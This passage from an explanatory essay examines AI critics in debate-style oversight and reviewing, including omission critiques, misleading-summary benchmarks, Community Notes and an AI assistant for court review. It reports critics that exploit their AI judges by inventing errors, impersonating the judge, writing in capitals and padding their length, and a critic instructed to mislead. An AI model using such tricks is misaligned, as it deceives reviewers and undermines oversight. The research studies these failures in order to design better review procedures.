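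The DeepMind team points to the difficulty of the problems. Wells and colleagues used easier ones, which their starting model could already mostly solve and the judge could already mostly assess. The team thinks this is why Wells and colleagues limited their model's reasoning to 768 tokens (a few hundred words). Both the solver and the critic had more to learn on the DeepMind problems.

The difficulty of the problems could affect the critic's honesty because it determines how often there is a real error to find. Suppose the solver is right on 95% of problems and the critic earns a reward only when the judge rejects the answer. An honest critic can win at most 5% of cases, and every further win requires a false alarm. If the solver is right on 75% of problems, as the DeepMind solver was at its best, an honest critic can win up to 25%, so it has more reason to become good at finding real errors.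 For the same reason, a critic trained to review mostly sound texts and rewarded for objections would learn mainly from false alarms.

The judges' ability may also matter. Wang's results suggest that better judges are fooled less deeply, and the DeepMind team used more capable models than Wells and colleagues did. The DeepMind team also updated the whole model during training. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which difference was decisive.

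The two experiments also differ less than their headlines suggest. Without a word limit, the DeepMind critic exploited its judge too, and in both experiments the solver improved even though the critic was not reliably honest. The DeepMind team also instructed a critic to mislead the weakened judge. It invented arithmetic errors throughout training and the judge believed many of them, yet the solver's accuracy rose by a similar amount. A solver can learn from a judge who is often wrong, as long as right answers still win more often than wrong ones.

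The critics in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues could agree with the answer and were not trained to win, so they had no incentive to invent flaws. The tests used code and logic puzzles, and compared debate with an open consultancy in which the solver defended its own answer. In three of five model pairings, adding a critic lowered the AI judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points and left its rejection rate for right answers roughly unchanged. When these critics were wrong, they had usually approved a bad answer and rarely invented a flaw.

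In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising right answers, and it brought no benefit. It also seemed to discourage the judge from checking answers itself. Without a critic, one judge, gpt-oss-20B, had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts. With a critic, that share fell to between 16% and 31%. So even a critic that doesn't try to win can lead an AI judge to rely on the critic's word, much as GPT-4's review kept human developers focused on the lines it had commented on.

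### From AI judges to human reviewers

A critic that works well in training may still be unsuitable for helping a reviewer, because its honesty matters more in reviewing. The DeepMind team keeps only the solver's first answer in deployment and discards the critic. In the blog post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the team compares the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney and accepts that it may lie, as long as the solver learns to give correct answers. The critic's attacks, even unfair ones, force the solver to produce work that can withstand them. A reviewer, however, reads the critic's claims and acts on them. Trębacz and colleagues accept an over-sensitive critic in training, but false alarms do more harm in reviewing, because an author whose sound report is rejected may have no second chance.

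These tricks may not work on people. Impersonating the judge, writing in capitals and writing at length all worked on AI judges, but a human reviewer might find the first two absurd. The evidence that length sways people is weaker than the evidence that it sways machines. In the detective debates, the effect of length was not statistically significant, and the added length came with an extra argument. In the quiz experiment, the amount of text may have helped Claude, but the estimate was too uncertain to tell. Khan and colleagues had already found that persuasiveness to AI judges only imperfectly predicts persuasiveness to people.

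That is only partly reassuring, because none of the experiments with trained critics measured their effect on human judges. A critic trained on people's verdicts would learn whatever persuades people, which might be a calm, expert tone that nobody recognises as a trick. In the detective debates, judges rarely noticed rhetoric even when a model followed a simple recipe for it.

Word limits would be fairly easy to test on people. Researchers could take critiques that experts had judged right or wrong, show some reviewers the full versions and others versions cut to 100 words, and count the flaws caught and the false alarms separately. A short critique has less room for persuasive detail and is quicker to check. But it also has less room for the evidence that would let a reviewer verify a real flaw, so reviewers might reject both right and wrong objections more often.

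## Reviewing long texts for omitted context

A critique is harder to check when it concerns something the text doesn't contain. Suppose the critic of the drug trial report objects that the report omits an earlier trial of the same drug. The reviewer has to decide whether the missing trial matters, and she can't settle that by looking more closely at a figure.

An *omission critique* is a claim that a text misleads because it leaves out a fact. AI critics often write them. In OpenAI's 2022 experiment with summaries, most of the model's critiques were about coverage.

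### True sentences that mislead

One way to review a long text is to split it into separate claims and check each one. This catches invented facts, but it can miss what the claims imply together, and so pass a text that gives a false overall impression even though every sentence is true. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, credits Chan and colleagues with observing that a logically sound claim can still mislead because readers infer more than the premises support.

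*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces a benchmark called MontageLie to test this. In one example, Mike is violent, he and Amy break up, and she later goes out with John. A reordered version puts the outing first, so it seems to have provoked the violence.

The benchmark starts from 1,303 summaries of television episodes and books. GPT-4o-mini split each summary into events, and a program shuffled them. GPT-4o-mini then wrote new summaries in the shuffled order. In the easiest versions, 80% to 90% of event pairs are in the wrong order, and in the hardest, 5% to 15% are. AI evaluators scored how well each summary matched its source. The table shows how often a correct summary scored higher than a misleading one, where 50% is chance.

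| Method | Correct summary scored higher |
|---|---|
| Checking each fact separately (FactScore) | 50% |
| Checking each sentence separately (AlignScore) | 57% |
| Reading the whole text (GPT-4o-mini) | 64% |
| Checking each fact and the order of events (DoveScore) | 65% |

FactScore and DoveScore also ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the same model did 14 points worse when it checked facts one at a time than when it read the whole text. A better model would probably raise the 64%, since GPT-4o-mini is small and old, but it couldn't fix FactScore, because even a perfect fact-checker passes a text in which every fact is true.

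Zheng and colleagues' DoveScore lowers a summary's score when its events are out of order. For example, a summary might contain eight events and two descriptions, all true, but with 30% of the pairs of events reversed. Checking only the facts would give this summary a score of 1. DoveScore multiplies the events' share of the total by 0.7, which gives 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.76. In practice, DoveScore did only slightly better than a plain reading of the whole text.

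The misleading summaries contain some false claims, because the model that wrote them had instructions to present each event as happening after the one before. A reviewer with the source could catch the deception by checking dates. Omissions are harder to catch, because every summary leaves things out. The correct and misleading summaries both averaged about 260 words, while the sources averaged about 4,200.

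Newer benchmarks do test omission, again with AI models. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) uses news previews that are factually correct but give a different impression from the full article. Open models often failed to compare the two and so missed the omission. The missing material was typically local background, which is easier to overlook than a complete change of angle. In *RCMN* (2026), models given a message and brief context could often predict how readers would interpret it, but they were much less reliable at identifying how it misled, particularly when it did so by leaving something out.

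AI judges may also have trouble expressing the right verdict on such texts. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) gave them a separate label for conflicting cases, including claims that are literally true but omit context that would change the impression, and instructed them not to mark these claims as refuted. The judges still used the label too rarely.

### The three parts of an omission critique

An omission critique makes three claims:

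- The fact is true.
- The text left it out.
- Including it would change a fair reader's conclusion.

The last of these is the critique's claim to *materiality*. A critique fails if any of the three is wrong.

Reviewers can determine whether the fact is true, at least when good sources exist. Software can sometimes do this for numbers. *SoK* describes VeriFin, a system that checks financial claims against company filings. It accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while other methods accepted between 6 and 92.

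A judge can check whether a text left out a fact by reading the text, though a long one takes some searching because the fact may be in a footnote or an appendix, or worded differently. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* gives the example of a reviewer who complains that a paper has no ablation studies (tests that remove one part of a method at a time) when the paper does include them.

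No source can settle materiality in the same way. PolitiFact's rating scale, which *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025) reproduces, relies heavily on judgments of materiality. A "true" statement has nothing *significant* missing, a "half true" one leaves out *important* details or takes things out of context, and a "mostly false" one ignores *critical* facts that would give a different impression. Two fact-checkers could agree on every fact and on what the statement omits, but still choose different labels because they disagree about how much the omission matters.

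Whether an omission is material also depends on what readers already know and how they will use the text. The missing earlier trial may matter a great deal to a doctor choosing a treatment but not at all to an accountant checking what the new trial cost.

Researchers could test the effect of an omission by giving some readers the text alone and others the text with the missing fact, then comparing their conclusions. *What's Left Unsaid?* does something similar with simulated readers. But such an experiment would show only whether the fact changes readers' conclusions, not whether it should, because an irrelevant fact that sounds damaging might change them too.

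*Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) sorts the omissions in news into eight types, such as missing background, missing comparisons and missing viewpoints. Real news had omissions too, and it simplified complex issues more often than misinformation did. A critic could therefore write a true complaint about omissions in almost any sound article.

### A worked example

A town council publishes this invented report:

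> The council installed speed cameras at ten junctions on 1 January 2025. These junctions had 60 injury crashes in 2024 and 40 in 2025. Average speeds there fell from 34 to 31 miles per hour. The council is considering cameras at ten more junctions.

Every sentence is true. Most readers will conclude that the cameras prevented about twenty crashes and that more cameras would prevent others.

An AI critic writes two critiques. One is about junctions without cameras:

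> The report leaves out ten similar junctions that the council shortlisted but left without cameras. Crashes there fell from 57 to 38, also by a third, after a bypass opened.

The other is about a fault:

> The report does not disclose that two of the ten cameras were out of service for three weeks in August, so its comparison is based on incomplete enforcement.

| | Junctions without cameras | Cameras out of service |
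|---|---|---|
| Is the fact true? | Yes (crash records) | Yes (maintenance log) |
| Did the report leave it out? | Yes (the report) | Yes (the report) |
| Would it change a fair reader's conclusion? | Yes: crashes fell as much without cameras | No: the fault was too small to matter |

A reviewer who checked only the facts would accept both critiques. The one about the fault may even look more serious, because "does not disclose" suggests that the council had something to hide.

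The council replies to both. It answers the point about junctions without cameras by writing that the report never said the cameras caused the fall in crashes, and that drivers did slow down. Both statements are true, but neither explains why crashes fell just as much at those junctions. The reviewer should still find the report misleading.

The council replies that the fault kept the two cameras off for 6 of the year's 520 camera-weeks, and that crashes still fell by a third, from 48 to 32, when those two junctions are excluded. The council accepts that the fault happened and that the report left it out. It disputes only that the omission matters, and the reviewer can check its figures, so she should reject this critique.

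Now suppose the council had a better reply, which was that in 2025 it had rebuilt most of the junctions without cameras, adding new traffic lights and crossings. The equal fall in crashes would no longer show that the cameras had little effect. The critique would itself have misled the reviewer by omission, even though every sentence in it was true. The council's original report would still not show that the cameras worked, so a careful reviewer might ask for it to include both the equal fall and the rebuilding.

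### Flawed critiques with real sources

*Helpful Agent Meets Deceptive Judge* (Ming, Ke and colleagues, 2025) tested how AI models respond to critiques built from real web pages. A model answered a question, and a critic told it that the answer was wrong. The model then in effect judged its own answer, with instructions to assess the critique and revise only when warranted.

The benchmark, WAFER-QA, contains 1,282 questions. For each one, an AI agent with web access searched three times for evidence for a wrong answer and found some every time. One question asks which product manufacturers can make using petroleum as a raw material, and the right answer is plastic soda bottles. The critic argues for aluminium cans, citing a refinery that makes coke from crude oil for aluminium smelters and the use of fossil fuels in mining and transport. Even if all of this is true, it doesn't make petroleum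 the raw material of a can.

After one such critique, the accuracy of most of the models fell by more than 50%. The exception was o4-mini, the newest model in the test.

On a separate set of school science questions, the critics had no web sources. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 76.0% when the critic expressed only vague doubt, and to 54.6% when it cited invented studies. Invented studies lowered o4-mini's accuracy only from 97.6% to 95.4%. The models date from April 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to mislead.

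Some of the changed answers on WAFER-QA may have been reasonable. Ming and colleagues kept only questions for which the web offered support for another answer, which favours ambiguous questions. When they told the models that they could give several answers or point out an ambiguity, the models did so in only 8% to 27% of cases, depending on the model and the critic.

The experiment provides no direct evidence about people. Quotations without a verdict did help people in Google DeepMind's fact-checking study, but that AI was not choosing quotations to mislead. In the hidden-text experiments, some advisers were doing so, and selective quotation was one of the main causes of people's mistakes. Asking a critic for sources therefore protects much better against invented facts than against irrelevant ones.

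### Letting readers decide what matters

Community Notes, a system on the social network X, lets users vote on whether omitted context is material. Users write short, sourced notes that add context to posts they think are misleading. Others rate the notes, and X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. X now lets AI programs write notes too, but *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) stresses that human contributors still decide which notes appear.

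For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people wrote on the same posts. Raters across the political spectrum gave the AI notes better ratings, though the advantage was smaller among those with strong political leanings.

Raters could also tick reasons for being dissatisfied. The table shows how often they chose each of three reasons when they rated a note unhelpful or only somewhat helpful.

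| Reason | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 24.0% | 22.6% |
| Missing key points | 38.4% | 39.0% |
| Note not needed | 36.6% | 25.7% |

Only the last difference is statistically significant. Dissatisfied raters complained about errors equally often, but they were considerably more likely to say that an AI note wasn't needed. Li and Bakker found that this often happened when the AI took a joke, satire or a personal opinion literally. The AI could find a fact that the post lacked, but it was worse at recognising when the fact didn't matter. It had already declined to write a note on 29% of the posts it received because it classified them as unlikely to mislead anyone.

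These are ratings, and nobody established which posts were misleading. A note that adds a persuasive but immaterial fact could get good ratings. Li and Bakker's figures therefore show where the AI and the raters disagreed about materiality, but not who was right.

Feedback from people doesn't easily correct this weakness. In February 2026, X introduced notes that the AI model Grok drafts and then revises after people rate them and suggest changes. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) sorted these suggestions by type in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*. About 21% concerned whether a note was needed at all, and 16% asked for more context. Nearly half of all suggestions contained neither a link nor a checkable claim.

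Grok rarely acted on suggestions about whether a note was needed. When it did, the note's helpfulness score rose about as much as after suggestions that challenged the main claim. Requests for more context brought no clear improvement. This analysis covers only 285 revisions, and other differences between the notes could explain the pattern. But the pattern is consistent with the idea that adding true context is easier than knowing which context a reader needs.

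Only 1.8% of these jointly written notes reached "helpful" status, compared with 14.1% of notes by AI alone and 9.0% of notes by people alone. That doesn't show that human suggestions make notes worse, since the final versions scored better than the first drafts. De and colleagues point to a lack of raters. The median jointly written note had 5 raters, compared with 12 for AI notes and 23 for human ones. Most of the posts had attracted no other notes, so they may also have been harder or less interesting cases.

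### Deciding in advance what a text must contain

It is easier to judge whether an omission matters when a rule states what a text has to include. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) studies debt cases in Los Angeles, where a court can rule for a company that has bought a debt if the defendant doesn't respond. Only 6% of defendants in debt cases respond, so usually nobody points out what the company has left out. Court staff have about four minutes to check a file, and the files average 55 pages.

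The law requires the company to supply, for example, the date of the last payment and evidence for it. If the evidence is missing, the reviewer doesn't have to judge whether a fair reader would care about the omission.

The researchers built an AI assistant that marks each requirement as satisfied or not satisfied. It first picks out quotations and tables from the file, and software keeps only those it can find in the original. The assistant then writes its recommendation from what remains. Law students reviewed cases with or without it. They had 80 minutes of training and up to ten minutes for each case.

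On average, students with the assistant were right about a requirement 5.3 percentage points more often and spent about a quarter less time on it. Worledge and colleagues also report how often students accepted valid cases and rejected invalid ones, so readers can assess caught errors and false alarms separately.

| Kind of defect (cases with it, of 204) | Defects caught, alone → with AI | Cases without the defect wrongly flagged, alone → with AI |
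|---|---|---|
| Should block the judgment (11) | 73% → 82% | 18% → 9% |
| Should reduce the sum (18) | 61% → 94% | 7% → 9% |
| Needs an amended filing (44) | 86% → 89% | 31% → 18% |

With the assistant, students caught one more of the 11 defects that should block a judgment, and their false alarms fell from about 35 to about 17. The opposite happened with the invented critic that always objects. The assistant could also report that a requirement was satisfied, and it was more accurate than unaided students on all seven requirements.

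The assistant still misled some students. Those who had it caught most of its mistakes, but on several requirements some followed a wrong recommendation where unaided students judged correctly. The numbers of serious defects are also small. When time ran out, the website marked unfinished requirements as satisfied, which may have reduced the number of defects that the slower, unaided students caught, but can't explain why they raised more false alarms.

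Nobody in the experiment saw the recommendations without the quotations, so the experiment can't show how much the quotations contributed. The good results may also depend on having a fixed list of requirements. An editor could write a similar list for some texts, though no list will cover every fact that could matter. For example, it could require any report of a before-and-after change to say what happened in a comparison group, which would have caught the problem with the speed cameras.

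### Letting reviewers weigh an AI's list

Scientific papers seldom come with such rules, so reviewers have to decide how much each weakness should count. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* uses the term *decision proportionality* for whether a weakness justifies its influence on the decision. The paper separates this from checking whether the criticism has supporting evidence and whether it interprets the work correctly.

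In the paper's feasibility study, an AI critique that listed strengths and weaknesses but gave no score led four people to rate a conference submission almost identically. All four found the task easier than an ordinary review, and only two looked at the submission itself. One of those two worried that the critique might be biased, and was the only participant to think the arrangement made the review worse.

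A long list of points may lead people to give scores nearer the middle because it doesn't show which points matter, though the study is too small to test this.

Another part of the study shows that the same criticisms can be weighed differently. ChatGPT read the original reviewers' comments on the submission without their scores and estimated the score that each set of comments supported. It estimated a 6 for the reviewer who had given a 3. Either the reviewer had given the weaknesses too much weight or ChatGPT had given them too little, and the written criticisms alone weren't enough to tell which.

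### A review procedure

The evidence suggests a procedure for reviewing long texts with a critic that supplies missing context. Experiments on other tasks support some of its steps, and the others are only inferences.

| Step | Evidence from human judges |
|---|---|
| The reviewer gives a verdict before seeing the critique | Inferred |
| The critic quotes its source and the passage affected | Tested elsewhere, with some benefit |
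| The critic states how the fact would change the conclusion | Inferred |
| The author replies to the actual critique | Tested elsewhere, with mixed results |
| The critique and the reply have a length limit | Inferred (tested only with an AI judge) |
| The organisation mixes in texts known to be sound | Tested elsewhere, as a way to measure errors |

Before seeing the critique, the reviewer reads the text and writes down its main conclusion and whether it seems justified. This early verdict should stop the critic from steering her first reading, as GPT-4's comments seem to have done with the software developers. It also lets others see which way the critique moved her. The debate experiments on COVID-19 and on new technologies collected early verdicts too, but they had no comparison group without them, so they can't show whether this step protects anyone. Reviewers might also become attached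 to their first answer and dismiss correct critiques.

**Quoted evidence.** The critic quotes the source of the missing fact, and software confirms that the quotation is genuine. The critic also quotes the sentence in the text that the fact would qualify. If it can't find such a sentence, the omission may not affect anything the text says. The court study and the fact-checking experiments give some support for using quotations, but WAFER-QA shows that real quotations can support a bad argument.

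The critic states the effect of the omission by completing two sentences: "A reader of this text would conclude that..." and "With the missing fact, the reader would conclude that..." For the junctions without cameras, the conclusion changes from "the cameras prevented about twenty crashes" to "crashes would probably have fallen anyway". For the fault, an honest critic would have to write nearly the same sentence twice. A dishonest or careless critic could still exaggerate the effect, but the reviewer would then have a specific claim about how much the omission matters, and could reject it.

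The author replies to the actual critique and states which of its three claims is wrong: that the fact is true, that the text omits it, or that it affects the conclusion. In several experiments, human judges were misled less often when an adviser faced an opponent than when the adviser argued alone, but in an early test, adding replies barely changed the judges' accuracy. A reply should therefore include something the reviewer can check, as the council did with its 520 camera-weeks.

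A length limit kept a trained critic from overwhelming an AI judge, but its effect on human judges is unknown. For omission critiques, it would make sense to count only the argument toward the limit, so that a critic doesn't drop quotations to save space. Limiting the number of critiques may matter as much, since a critic that lists ten minor omissions can make a text seem careless even if none of them is material.

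**Sound texts.** The organisation should include some texts that experts have already judged sound, without telling reviewers which, so that it can count false alarms. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides such texts for medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the invented language Lojban. Its datasets contain long solutions that experts have verified, and flawed ones with notes on the exact errors. With these notes, the organisation can check whether a judge who rejects a flawed solution has found the real problem or was right by luck.

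Sound texts are harder to define when the flaw is an omission, because every text leaves something out. One solution would be to make two shorter versions of a complete report, one without a fact that experts agree is decisive and the other without a fact they agree is immaterial. A critic would then object to both omissions, and judges should accept only the objection to the decisive one. Researchers already know how to make the misleading versions. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) cites work that turned real news into misinformation by removing facts step by step.

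An organisation would need a fair number of sound texts to estimate how often reviewers wrongly flag them. If reviewers flag 3 of 30, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 27%. If they flag 30 of 300, the range narrows to about 7% to 14%.

No study appears to have tested the whole procedure with human judges. The court study comes closest, with genuine quotations and a mix of valid and invalid cases, but its reviewers gave no early verdict and nobody replied to the AI. The peer-review study also had no author's reply, and it had no way to tell which rating was right. A proper test would randomly assign reviewers to work alone, with only the critique, or with the full procedure, and would count missed omissions and false alarms separately. It should also record how long each review takes, because the extra accuracy may not justify the time spent reading a long text, a critique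 and a reply.
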